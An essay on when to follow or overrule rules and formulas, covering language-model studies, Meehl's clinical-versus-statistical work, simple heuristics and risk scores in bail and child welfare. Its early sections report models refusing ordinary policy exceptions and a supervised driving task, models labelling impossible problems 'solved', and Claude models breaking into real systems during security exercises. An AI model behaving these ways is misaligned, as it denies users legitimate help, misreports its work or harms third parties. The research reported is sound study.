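These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers kept tasks that a model had failed and rewrote the ones it had passed. The models' behaviour after noticing a problem is more informative. In 44 per cent of all its replies, GLM-5.1 recognized that the task was impossible and went along with it anyway. When the researchers took replies of this kind from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task, more than 90 per cent of the new answers were correct.

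Telling a model to check first whether a task was feasible also raised its score. But Wu and colleagues included no matching feasible tasks, so a model that had merely become more likely to object to any request would have improved just as much. The results on paired scenarios make this possibility hard to dismiss.

An engineering test from October 2026 covers newer models and does include matching tasks. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) asked 12 models for calculations about steel beams and spinning disks. About half the designs were impossible, because the load would make the beam collapse or the disk was spinning faster than its bursting speed. The models had to give each reply one label, either "solved" or "cannot solve".

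Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra rejected all 38 impossible designs in the main test and accepted all 38 possible ones. GPT-6-Luna accepted 9 of the impossible designs and objected to 18 of the possible ones. Claude Opus 5 rejected only one of the 20 impossible beams, although it calculated the collapse load accurately when asked only for that. In one case the load was about 30 per cent above the collapse point, and Claude Opus 5 labelled the problem "solved" even though its reply stated that the load was above that point.

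Opus 5's failures were partly excusable, because three of the four quantities requested for each beam still had valid answers after a collapse and one label had to cover all four. But when Yang and Wang asked it only whether new designs were feasible, it rejected all 40 impossible ones and accepted all 40 possible ones. It could reliably recognize the exception but often failed to act on it when asked for a complete set of answers. Yang and Wang recommend testing these two abilities separately when software passes on a model's results automatically. The newer Opus 5.5 had both, at least for these two kinds of problem.

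### When someone has written the rule down

In the studies so far, the rule of thumb was implicit and the models were free to ignore it. Employees and AI agents more often work under an explicit policy, where noticing that a case is unusual is not enough. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) compared models with people in this position.

They wrote ten scenarios, each with a policy and a case that violates it, and varied the violation over six levels of severity. In one, a friend asks for flour for a birthday cake and says not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour in the shop costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the level. The other scenarios include a late term paper, a pizza delivery outside the permitted distance, a loan applicant with a low credit score and a family whose income is slightly too high for food stamps. In December 2024, 303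 people in the United States answered yes or no to all ten, each at a randomly chosen level, and explained their answers.

If the flour cost $10.01, 92.3 per cent of people would buy it. If a shirt had arrived torn, 72.7 per cent would accept its return, although the policy required shirts to be in their original condition. If no other cars were on the road, 83.3 per cent would drive through a red light to help someone who had fainted. And 79.1 per cent would immediately give food stamps to a family whose income was one dollar above the limit. People became stricter as the violation grew. Most would deliver a pizza a hundredth of a mile beyond the delivery limit, but 90.6 per cent refused to go 15 miles beyond it.

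The researchers asked 13 models the same questions: OpenAI's o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini; Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5; Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash Lite; and Meta's Llama 3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout. Most refused nearly every exception, however small the violation. There were ten scenarios at six levels, or 60 combinations. People refused significantly less often than the OpenAI models in all 60, and less often than the Claude models in 58, the Llama models in 55 and the Gemini models in 48.

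Many of these refusals are missed exceptions in the strict sense. A shop requires returns to be in their original condition so that customers can't return clothes they have damaged themselves, and refusing a shirt that arrived torn doesn't serve that purpose. By contrast, refusing to pay $25 for the flour is probably right. A model that refuses everything also gets such cases right, but without distinguishing them from the cases where it should make an exception.

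Asking the models to reason ethically made little difference. When the researchers told GPT-4o to decide about the flour by weighing the consequences, it refused because the friend might be upset about the extra cent. When told to decide by duty, it refused because the friend had given an instruction. It also refused when asked to consider what a virtuous person would do.

Step-by-step reasoning helped slightly. For GPT-4o-mini, it reduced the gap between the model's refusal rate and people's, averaged over the combinations, from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

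Further training on the people's answers worked much better. The researchers trained some copies of a model on bare yes-or-no answers and others on answers with explanations, using one scenario at a time. They also tested whether a model trained on explanations for one scenario did better on the others. The average gaps, in percentage points, were these:

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
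| No further training | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Trained on yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Trained on explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Trained on explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Training GPT-4o on 50 explanations brought its decisions closer to people's than training it on 303 answers without explanations. After training on the explanations, it nearly always bought the $10.01 flour, writing in one reply that it was "only a penny more". Gemini 2.5 Flash's decisions were slightly closer to people's after training on the answers alone than after training on the explanations. Results from only one of the two models therefore support the paper's general conclusion that models need to learn how people decide, and not just what they decide.

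The improvement on unfamiliar scenarios is the more important finding, because nobody can write training examples for every exception in advance. A model might narrow the gap with people just by refusing less often, regardless of severity. To test this, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues shuffled the levels of severity and compared the models' refusals with people's. The refusals matched most closely when the levels were in their true order, so the trained models had learned something about which violations matter more.

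The GPT-4o results cover fewer scenarios than the Gemini ones. OpenAI's training service rejected the explanations for five of the ten scenarios under its usage policies, without identifying which examples were at fault. It also rejected the yes-or-no answers about running the red light. The researchers thought this might be because that scenario involves physical danger.

### Is the strict answer always wrong?

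The study treats the majority's decision as the standard, and its format makes strictness look worse than it may be in practice. Every question allowed only a yes or no answer. In practice, a shopper who finds the flour at $10.01 can phone the friend, and a customer service agent can ask a manager or request a photograph of the torn shirt. Asking will often be the best response for an AI agent that can send a message, because it can then get the flour without having to decide how much authority it has. The test could not give credit for asking.

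The scenarios also state as fact things that an agent would normally have to take on trust. In the prompt, the shirt arrived torn, but a real agent would have only the customer's word for it. An employee who is too trusting loses the shop a few shirts. But if a retailer uses one model for all its customers, word may spread that a particular story always works, and the model could then wrongly make the same exception thousands of times.

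The user may also want strictness. A person who gives an agent a payment card and a $10 limit may care less about one cent than about knowing that the limit will hold. The agent can't tell from the number alone whether the limit is rough or firm, and a user who finds that the agent overspent once has to wonder how far over it will go next time. Flexibility is easy to defend with the flour, where the likely loss is a cake, but harder to defend in lending or university admissions, where whoever set the threshold may have had reasons that the scenario leaves out.

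DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues accept that following rules rigidly may be better when exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many other people. They also note that professionals might follow policy more closely than the members of the public they tested. Their results are good evidence that the models ignored how severe a violation was, but weaker evidence about how often a model should make an exception.

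Models refused too many exceptions in the policy study but made too many in the paired scenarios. A preference for whichever choice looks more careful would explain both results. Under an explicit policy, the careful choice is to follow the policy, and in the paired scenarios it is to allow for an obstacle that may not exist. Llama 4 Scout, which was tested in both studies, made more false exceptions than any other model in the paired scenarios, and the Llama models as a group were much stricter than people about policies. This explanation is tentative because the studies addressed different questions and most of the models appeared in only one of them.

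*DrivingBench* (2026) tested whether language models could drive a real Toyota Corolla. During development, GPT-6 Astra often refused to drive, even when assured that a licensed driver had a foot over the brake. The older GPT-5.6 Sol consistently drove when given the same instructions and tools. Refusing to control a moving car is a reasonable rule of thumb for a language model, but a supervised test with a driver ready to brake is arguably an exception. Astra's refusals also depended on how the researchers presented the task, so they don't seem to reflect a consistent judgement about the danger.

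Caution does not explain every error. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. It said the models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that their surroundings were real. In a simulated repeat of the most serious case, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for the earlier Claude Mythos 5.

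## When should a person overrule a formula that is usually right?

A formula is a fixed statistical method that turns recorded facts about a case into a prediction. Unlike most rules of thumb, it usually comes with a record of how often it has been right, so anyone who overrules it needs a reason to expect to be right more often.

Researchers have been comparing formulas with experts for almost a century. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of men on parole in Illinois. He checked 21 facts about each man, including his age, his offence and whether he had held a job, and counted the favourable ones. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts that only one of the 68 men with 16 or more favourable facts committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

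Prison psychiatrists judged the same men but were undecided about many of them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes the psychiatrists as markedly worse than Burgess's count at predicting who would fail. By Recht's figures, though, one psychiatrist matched the count when predicting violations, with both right 51 per cent of the time. Another was right 30 per cent of the time.

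Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected about 20 comparisons of this kind in a 1954 book. In a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, he counted 27. The formula was clearly more accurate in 17 of them, the two methods were about equal in ten, and the clinicians were ahead in none. ("Clinician" in this literature means any human judge, including parole officers and members of admissions committees.)

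The largest review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and clinicians in 6 to 16 per cent, depending on how the data were analysed. The rest were roughly ties. In 1996, Grove and Meehl had scored the same 136 studies as 64 for the formula, 64 ties and eight for the clinician. They looked for something the eight had in common that might point to a field in which people did better, but found nothing.

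In that count, a "tie" is any difference smaller than the one between 50 and 60 per cent correct, so a clinician could be several points ahead of or behind the formula. Grove and Meehl would favour the formula in a tie anyway, because it is cheaper. Meehl calculated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision.

In most of the studies, the clinicians also had all the information the formula used and more. The formula never had facts that the clinicians lacked. Experience and years of training didn't make much difference, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had material from an interview.

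*Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge* (Luchins, 2012) objects that these experiments tested discrete decisions in a laboratory, which is not how doctors work. But some of the evidence comes from real decisions. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study of parole in Pennsylvania, where the board followed its interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. The interviewers' ratings were almost useless for predicting how the released prisoners behaved over the next year (the highest correlation was 0.06, where 1 would be perfect). A formula using three facts from the file reached 0.22, which is still weak, and the researchers could follow only the prisoners whom the board had released.

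Luchins has a stronger argument about discrete decisions. Meehl limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers, and thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended ones.

### How experts lose to their own observations

In a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal, pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their nine feature ratings modestly predicted survival. The pathologists had noticed useful information on the slides but failed to combine it well in their heads.

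People do worse than formulas partly because they are inconsistent. Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* describes nine radiologists who judged the same stomach ulcers on separate occasions and contradicted themselves around 20 per cent of the time. A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, and this alone can make it more accurate than a person. In one study, researchers fitted a formula to each clinical psychologist's past judgements, and the formulas were better than most of the psychologists at telling psychotic patients from neurotic ones. Each formula kept the psychologist's opinions about which facts matter but left out the day-to-day variation.

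Dawes and his co-authors split a clinician's judgement into random variation, a part that a weighted sum of the recorded facts can reproduce, and a steady remainder that might reflect intuition. Only the weighted-sum part is related to actual outcomes. A talent for noticing exceptions should appear in the remainder, so this result counts against trusting expert intuition. However, a talent that matters in one case out of a hundred would barely affect a correlation across all cases.

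People can also see exceptions where there are none. Dawes found that a minimum score based on grades and tests would have screened out 55 per cent of the applicants whom a graduate admissions committee rejected, and none whom it accepted. Before adopting the minimum at the University of Oregon, he tried it for another year. He told his colleagues on the committee that they would see only applicants above the minimum, but he secretly passed on anyone below it who seemed to have a special strength. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each one, somebody above the minimum had a comparable strength and better scores.

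The Oregon test showed that an unusual applicant is not necessarily an exception to the formula, though someone reading only that applicant's file might easily have argued for admission. The test compared the formula with the committee's own preferences, so it can't show whether the rejected applicants would have done well.

The few results in favour of people come mostly from medicine. In two studies from 1989, doctors who had seen the patients themselves made better predictions than a formula. They may have noticed something that wasn't among the formula's inputs. One of the formulas was APACHE-II, a scoring system for critically ill patients. Its successor, APACHE-III, later did better than doctors at predicting which intensive-care patients would leave hospital alive.

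### Does the scoring favour the formula?

Recht accepts the evidence but argues that Meehl's terms make the result true almost by definition. Under those terms, there are only a few possible outcomes, the facts are machine-readable, and only average success counts.

The argument runs as follows. Write x for a person's recorded facts and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Let p be the prediction and S(p, y) the penalty for predicting p when the outcome is y. Over N people the average penalty is

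average penalty = (1/N) × Σ S(pᵢ, yᵢ).

People with the same recorded facts must receive the same prediction, so they can be put into groups. If n(x) people have the facts x, and the event happens to a fraction q(x) of them, then

average penalty = Σ [n(x)/N] × [q(x) S(p(x), 1) + (1 − q(x)) S(p(x), 0)],

where the sum now runs over the groups. Each group has its own term, so the best prediction for a group depends only on the penalty and on q(x), the rate at which the event happens in that group. If the penalty is the squared error, (p − y)², the best prediction is simply q(x). Estimating a rate is a matter of counting past cases, which is what a formula does.

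Suppose that 100 prisoners look identical on paper and that 30 of them will reoffend. A formula that predicts "will not reoffend" for everyone is right 70 times. A psychiatrist who knows the rate picks out 30 prisoners as future reoffenders, using intuition that carries no information. On average, the psychiatrist will be right about 9 of those 30 and 49 of the other 70, or 58 in all. To do better than the formula, the psychiatrist must be right about more than half of the prisoners picked out.

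Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of a scoring method determines the best procedure. The point is sound, but it applies to the best possible formula, which someone could work out only after seeing all the outcomes. Real formulas are based on old cases and often use crude weights, and in most of the studies the people they were compared with had additional information, so there was no mathematical guarantee that the formulas would do as well as they did.

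Recht also lists ways formulas can fail. A formula may use too few facts or too many, or lack data on some people. The rates it relies on may also change later. Technology companies constantly retrain their systems for this reason, but medical risk assessments can stay the same for decades despite becoming ineffective within years.

The proof leaves room for an override in two ways. It compares predictions based on the same recorded facts, so it doesn't cover a person who knows something that isn't in the record. It also allows any penalty for errors, including the actual harm each mistake does, but the published comparisons mostly measured hit rates or correlations. A method that is right more often may still make the more harmful errors.

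### Simple rules in a changing world

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long defended rules of thumb. He argues that when the future is uncertain, people who ignore most of the available information can make better predictions than a complex model. His argument seems to favour human judgement over formulas.

His best-known example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from people's Google searches. Google's engineers started with 50 million search queries and chose 45 variables. After the model missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009, they raised the number to about 160. The new version then overestimated the share of doctor visits due to flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. According to Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, many people had searched for flu terms out of curiosity rather than because they felt ill. Google closed the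 service in 2015.

*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek, Gigerenzer and colleagues, 2022) compared Google's model with a rule that uses a single number. The rule predicts that this week's share of flu visits will equal the share in the latest weekly report. From March 2007 to August 2015, using the final, corrected reports, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points and Google's was 0.38. With the reports available at the time, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42, and a slightly more elaborate formula fitted to the same single number did better than both, with an error of 0.24. Google's model was the most sophisticated of the three and the least accurate.

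The usual explanation divides a model's error into bias and variance. If you built the model many times, each time from a different sample of past data, bias would be the gap between the average of its predictions and the truth, and variance would be how much the predictions differed from one sample to another. Adding adjustable parameters tends to reduce bias but increase variance, because the model starts to fit chance patterns in the sample. The flu rule has no adjustable parameters, so its variance is zero, and it will have the smaller total error if its bias isn't much larger. Katsikopoulos and colleagues can't say exactly how much bias and variance each contributed, because Google kept its algorithm secret.

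Simple rules can also match or beat statistical models in business. Managers at an airline and a clothing company assumed that a customer who had bought nothing for nine months would not come back. They were wrong about 23 per cent of the airline's customers and 17 per cent of the clothing company's, while a standard statistical model was wrong about 27 and 25 per cent. The two methods tied at an online music retailer. In a review of 97 comparisons, complex forecasting models had 27 per cent more error on average than simple ones. Complex models do better where conditions are stable, as in chess or face recognition.

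*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) reports that in 7,875 trials with seven language models, more reasoning made the answers worse on questions that have no settled answer, as a theory of simple rules had predicted. It is hard to know how much weight to give this result, because answers to such questions are also hard to grade.

None of this shows that people should overrule formulas. The winner in each of these comparisons was a fixed rule applied to every case without exception, and by that standard the flu rule is itself a formula. Behavioral Scientist's article on simple heuristics notes that many of the formulas in Meehl's book were just as simple, often only a count of facts for and against. On that reading, Gigerenzer and Meehl largely agree that simple rules work well, and that they work better when people don't apply them by feel. Grove and Meehl add that weighted formulas did somewhat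 better than plain counts, so the simplest rule is not always the best.

It is still unclear whether people do better than formulas when conditions suddenly change, because most of the comparisons took place in stable conditions. Google's first flu model was trained on years when flu came in winter, so an epidemiologist who knew that a new virus was spreading in summer 2009 had good reason to disregard the model.

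### The broken leg

In Meehl's example of a justified override, a sociologist's formula gives a 90 per cent probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday. Then the sociologist learns that the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast. Nobody would stick with the formula, which has no variable for broken legs because they are too rare.

In the 1957 article, Meehl gave four reasons why this override is so safe. A broken leg is an objective fact that anyone can check. Its effect on mobility is nearly certain and known to everyone. That effect doesn't depend on the person's other characteristics, such as how much they like films. And the prediction doesn't rely on a disputed theory of how people behave.

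Some of the cases Robodebt mishandled pass this test easily. An officer can check a payslip showing that a person started work in January, and it follows that the person had no wages from that job in December. A parole officer's feeling that a prisoner has "turned a corner" fails on all four counts. John's heart attack falls in between, because his need for a hospital is about as clear as a broken leg, but Mary's fitness to drive is less clear.

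Grove and Meehl think that professionals use the broken-leg exception far too often as an excuse for trusting their instincts. They argue that when a clinician and a formula make yes-or-no predictions about the same cases, any difference in their accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree, and in each of those exactly one of them is right. If clinicians were right in most of the disagreements, they would be more accurate overall, and the studies show that they are not. So when clinicians depart from the formula because they believe they have seen a broken leg, they must tend to be wrong.

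The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion is too strong. About half of the studies were ties, and in an exact tie the clinician wins half of the disagreements. Many of the clinicians also never saw the formula's prediction, so they can't have deliberately overruled it. Grove and Meehl concede part of this. Most disagreements may come from poor weighting and inconsistency, in which case a few good overrides could be hidden among many accidental ones. Telling clinicians to stop making exceptions might then remove the good overrides but leave the inconsistency, making the results worse. In 1996 they knew of no study that had looked into this, but field research on professionals has since begun to do so.

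They also argue that rare facts matter because there are so many of them. A broken leg may turn up in only one case in a thousand, but fifty facts that rare could affect up to 5 per cent of all cases. A designer can't deal with them by making the formula ever more detailed, because just ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups, most of which would contain too few people to give a reliable rate.

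### What it costs to catch an exception

Even an observant person can make a good formula worse. Suppose that 1 per cent of cases are exceptions, and that the formula is wrong about all of them but right about 90 per cent of the ordinary cases. A reviewer catches 80 per cent of the exceptions, an excellent rate, but also reverses the formula in 5 per cent of the ordinary cases, choosing those cases no better than at random.

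In 1,000 cases there are 10 exceptions, and the reviewer corrects 8 of them. The reviewer also reverses an average of 49.5 of the 990 ordinary cases. The formula was right in 90 per cent of those, so the reversals make 44.55 correct predictions wrong and, by luck, 4.95 wrong predictions right. That adds a net 39.6 errors among the ordinary cases.

| Errors per 1,000 cases | Formula alone | With the reviewer |
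|---|---|---|
| On the 10 exceptions | 10 | 2 |
| On the 990 ordinary cases | 99 | 138.6 |
| Total | 109 | 140.6 |

The reviewer prevents 8 missed exceptions but adds 39.6 ordinary errors. If every error does equal harm, the formula would do better alone. The reviewer is worth having only if a missed exception does at least 4.95 times as much harm as an ordinary error (39.6 ÷ 8).

In every thousand cases, this person makes 57.5 overrides. In eight of them, they are right about something the formula could not have taken into account, but fewer than a quarter of the overrides improve the prediction. The person would probably still feel successful, because "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss", as the nineteenth-century logician Jevons wrote in a line that Grove and Meehl quote.

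To put the same calculation in general terms, let e be the share of cases that are exceptions, h the share of exceptions that the reviewer catches, r the share of ordinary cases that the reviewer reverses, and a the formula's accuracy on ordinary cases. Per case, the reviewer prevents e × h missed exceptions and adds (1 − e) × r × (2a − 1) ordinary errors. The factor 2a − 1 is the share of reversals that do harm, a, minus the share that help by luck, 1 − a. Overriding pays if

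cost of a missed exception ÷ cost of an ordinary error > [(1 − e) × r × (2a − 1)] ÷ (e × h).

The table below changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the example | A missed exception must cost at least |
|---|---|
| None | 4.95 times an ordinary error |
| The reviewer catches every exception | 3.96 times |
| The reviewer catches only 40% of exceptions | 9.9 times |
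| The reviewer reverses 2.5% of ordinary cases | 2.5 times |
| The reviewer reverses 1% of ordinary cases | 0.99 times |
| Exceptions are 0.1% of cases | 50 times |
| The formula is right on only 60% of ordinary cases | 1.2 times |

Avoiding needless reversals matters more than catching every exception. A reviewer who never misses an exception lowers the required ratio only from about five to about four, while one who makes half as many needless reversals lowers it to 2.5. The rarity of exceptions matters most. When only one case in a thousand is an exception, a reviewer with the same habits does harm unless a missed exception is 50 times as bad as an ordinary error.

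The calculation assumes there are only two possible answers, so reversing a wrong prediction always makes it right. With more than two, the reviewer could replace one wrong answer with another. If there were no lucky corrections at all, the required ratio would rise to about 5.6, and it would rise further if reviewers sometimes noticed an exception correctly but failed to find the right answer.

The example also assumes that the reviewer is no more likely to reverse the formula in an ordinary case when it is wrong than when it is right. A reviewer with some skill would do better. If the formula had been wrong in 30 per cent of the ordinary cases the reviewer reversed, instead of 10 per cent, the ratio would fall to about 2.5. If it had been wrong in more than half of them, those reversals would reduce errors even if there were no exceptions to catch.

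Finally, this example treats all ordinary errors as equally harmful, but often they aren't. Sending home a patient who is having a heart attack is far worse than keeping a healthy one in hospital overnight, so a ratio of five is easy to reach. But if the designers know the relative harms in advance, they can have the formula admit patients at a lower level of risk, and it will apply that threshold to everyone. Overrides are more useful for facts that nobody could have planned for.

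### Keeping a record of hunches

People tend to believe that they can tell a real exception from a passing doubt. In his 1954 book, Meehl proposed testing this by having clinicians record how confident they were, then counting how often they were right when they felt surer than usual. If they still did worse than the formula in those cases, the clinic should ignore their added confidence.

Suppose the reviewer in the example has to mark each override as "certain" or "hunch". After some years, the clinic finds that in every thousand cases, the certain overrides catch 6 of the 8 exceptions the reviewer catches. They also reverse the formula in only 5 ordinary cases, sometimes correctly by luck, which adds 4 errors on balance. The certain overrides therefore do more good than harm even if all errors are equally bad. The hunches catch the other 2 exceptions but add 35.6 ordinary errors, so they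 would be worth acting on only if missing an exception were at least about 18 times as bad as an ordinary error. The clinic could then accept the certain overrides and refuse the hunches.

The records might equally show that confidence is worthless. Dawes and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to pick the winners of a baseball award from pairs of candidates. The researchers told them, correctly, that the player whose team had finished higher won 70 per cent of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they followed the rule less often. Neither group did as well on average as someone who followed it every time. In a similar experiment, experts who were given a simple rule for telling psychosis from neurosis also did worse than the rule. Dawes and his co-authors caution that researchers had run such experiments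 in only a few settings.

Meehl argued that people should overrule the formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom". Grove and Meehl also advise clinicians to set a high threshold. The example supports this advice as long as exceptions are rare and neither error is much worse than the other. It supports the advice less well when a missed exception would be a disaster and a needless override only a nuisance.

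Designers can also use a record of overrides to improve the formula. If the same reason keeps coming up, it is no longer too rare to count, and they can add it. Dawes and his co-authors recommend adding even subjective impressions, such as how much an interviewer liked a candidate. The interviewer gives a rating, the formula includes it, and the results show how much weight it deserves.

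## When professionals overrule a risk score, are they right?

Researchers have studied bail courts and child protection agencies to find out whether professionals override risk scores in the right cases. In both, a formula calculates the score from official records, and someone who sees the score makes the final decision. Most bail judges in one large American city did worse when they overrode the score than the formula would have done alone. Child protection staff, however, often made good decisions when the score was wrong, and in a randomised trial children came to less harm when staff could see a score.

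### Bail judges in one American city

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 of these decisions by 62 judges in a mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, the judges were supposed to release most defendants and consider only the risk of misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again before trial.

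For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A formula calculated each score by adding up points for facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges. A 6 for new arrest, which occurred in about 16 per cent of cases, produced a recommendation to detain. The report also gave details that the formula did not use, such as the defendant's address, a description of the charges and any warnings from a pretrial services officer. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which took place by video link and usually lasted less than five minutes.

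Judges overrode the formula's recommendation in 18 per cent of cases. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants it would have released, and released 54 per cent of those it would have detained.

An override doesn't always mean that the judge disagrees about who is risky. A lenient judge may accept the formula's ranking of defendants but draw the line in a different place. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the formula at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. For each judge they calculated

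difference = M(judge) − M(formula),

where M is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. A positive difference means that the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

Court records show M(judge) directly, but not M(formula), because some defendants whom the formula would have released were in jail, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. Treating them like released defendants with the same score would assume that the judge had no good reason to detain them, which is the point in dispute. The share of judges who did worse than the formula could be anything from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on whether none, some or all of the detained defendants would have behaved badly.

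Angelova and colleagues got round this by using the court's rota. Which judge heard a case depended on who was on duty, so judges on comparable shifts saw similar defendants, but some released far more of them than others. In an invented example, one judge releases 80 per cent of the defendants whose scores fall below a certain cutoff, and 12 per cent of those released commit misconduct. Another judge releases 90 per cent, and 13 per cent of those released commit misconduct. A line through these two points reaches 14 per cent at a release rate of 100 per cent. That is an estimate of the misconduct rate if everyone below the cutoff went free, as they would under the formula. The researchers fitted such lines to the results of all 62 judges for many cutoffs, which let them estimate the formula's misconduct rate at any judge's release rate.

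On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the formula at the same release rates. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the formula, while 10 per cent did better. An estimated 69 per cent would have done better by choosing whom to release at random. The 90 and 10 per cent figures also appear in the version Angelova and colleagues later published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

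It may seem incredible that judges could do worse than chance, but the overall rates show how:

| Defendants released | Misconduct among them |
|---|---|
| The 83% whom the judges actually released | 15.9% |
| Everyone (estimate) | 14.7% |
| Only those the formula recommended releasing (estimate) | 13.8% |

Releasing people at random would give the same misconduct rate as releasing everyone, 14.7 per cent. The rate among the people the judges released was higher, so the people they kept in jail must have been less risky on average than those they let out. The figures imply that only about 9 per cent of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct. This estimate is very rough, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7 per cent would change it by about six points. Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, about 15 incidents per 100 defendants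 instead of 13, because more people would have been free to commit it.

For most of these judges, therefore, overrides did more to create false exceptions than to catch real ones. The share of judges who did better than the formula is less certain, because the margin of error around the 10 per cent runs from almost none to more than 20 per cent. But luck alone is unlikely to explain their results. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in one half predicted performance in the other (a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise).

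### What set the better judges apart

The better judges overrode the score about as often as their colleagues, at similar scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. Experience, sex, race and political party made no clear difference to which judges did better. The only characteristic that did was a career in law enforcement, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

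To find out what the two groups were doing differently, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the facts that the formula used. In earlier experiments, a formula fitted to a psychologist's past judgements did better than the psychologist. The weaker judges likewise did worse than the model of their decisions, so whatever they added to the recorded facts was mostly noise. The better judges did better than the model, apparently because they used relevant information that the formula didn't have.

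The reports suggest that the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct, and too little to the pretrial officer's warnings, which are a good one. They also detained more low-risk defendants if they had just heard a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. This had no detectable effect on misconduct rates. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race. The better judges also made more use of conditions such as addiction treatment or counselling, while the weaker ones relied more on money bail.

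These comparisons are only suggestive. There were few judges, and the researchers counted a judge as "better" than the formula unless they estimated at least a 90 per cent chance that the judge did worse. The "better" group therefore probably includes some judges who did no better than the formula.

Studies of other professions have also found many poor overrides. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which managers who often overruled a hiring test ended up with worse employees. In another, most of doctors' departures from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification.

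A randomised trial in another court, reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), had a different result. A judge received a risk score in some cases but not in others. The score did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score or a language model would have made them less accurate. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in court, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain that the score was too harsh and would have imposed cash bail on more people who were not going to reoffend.

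The trial covered 1,891 cases but only one judge, who may have been among the minority who can outperform a formula. It also used a different formula, which may have been worse. The trial therefore doesn't contradict the finding that most judges in the other city did badly, but it shows that a court can't assume its formula is better than its judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing, partly because judges override them so often.

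### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to check whether people notice wrong risk scores, which is normally hard because nobody knows which scores are wrong. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline take calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that showed one number from 1 to 20, with no explanation. One model estimated the risk that the authorities would remove a child from home, and another estimated the risk that someone would call about the child again. The screen showed the highest score that any child in the case received from either model. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the call worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

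Later, the county discovered that the tool had been reading some nonzero values in its database as zero, so a family's score could leave out its past contact with the welfare system. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were clearly too low and others too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had decided up to December 2017.

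Staff investigated 66 per cent of all calls the tool flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to dismiss, but only 57 per cent of those it flagged by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. The outcomes supported their choices, as after investigating, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other families in that range.

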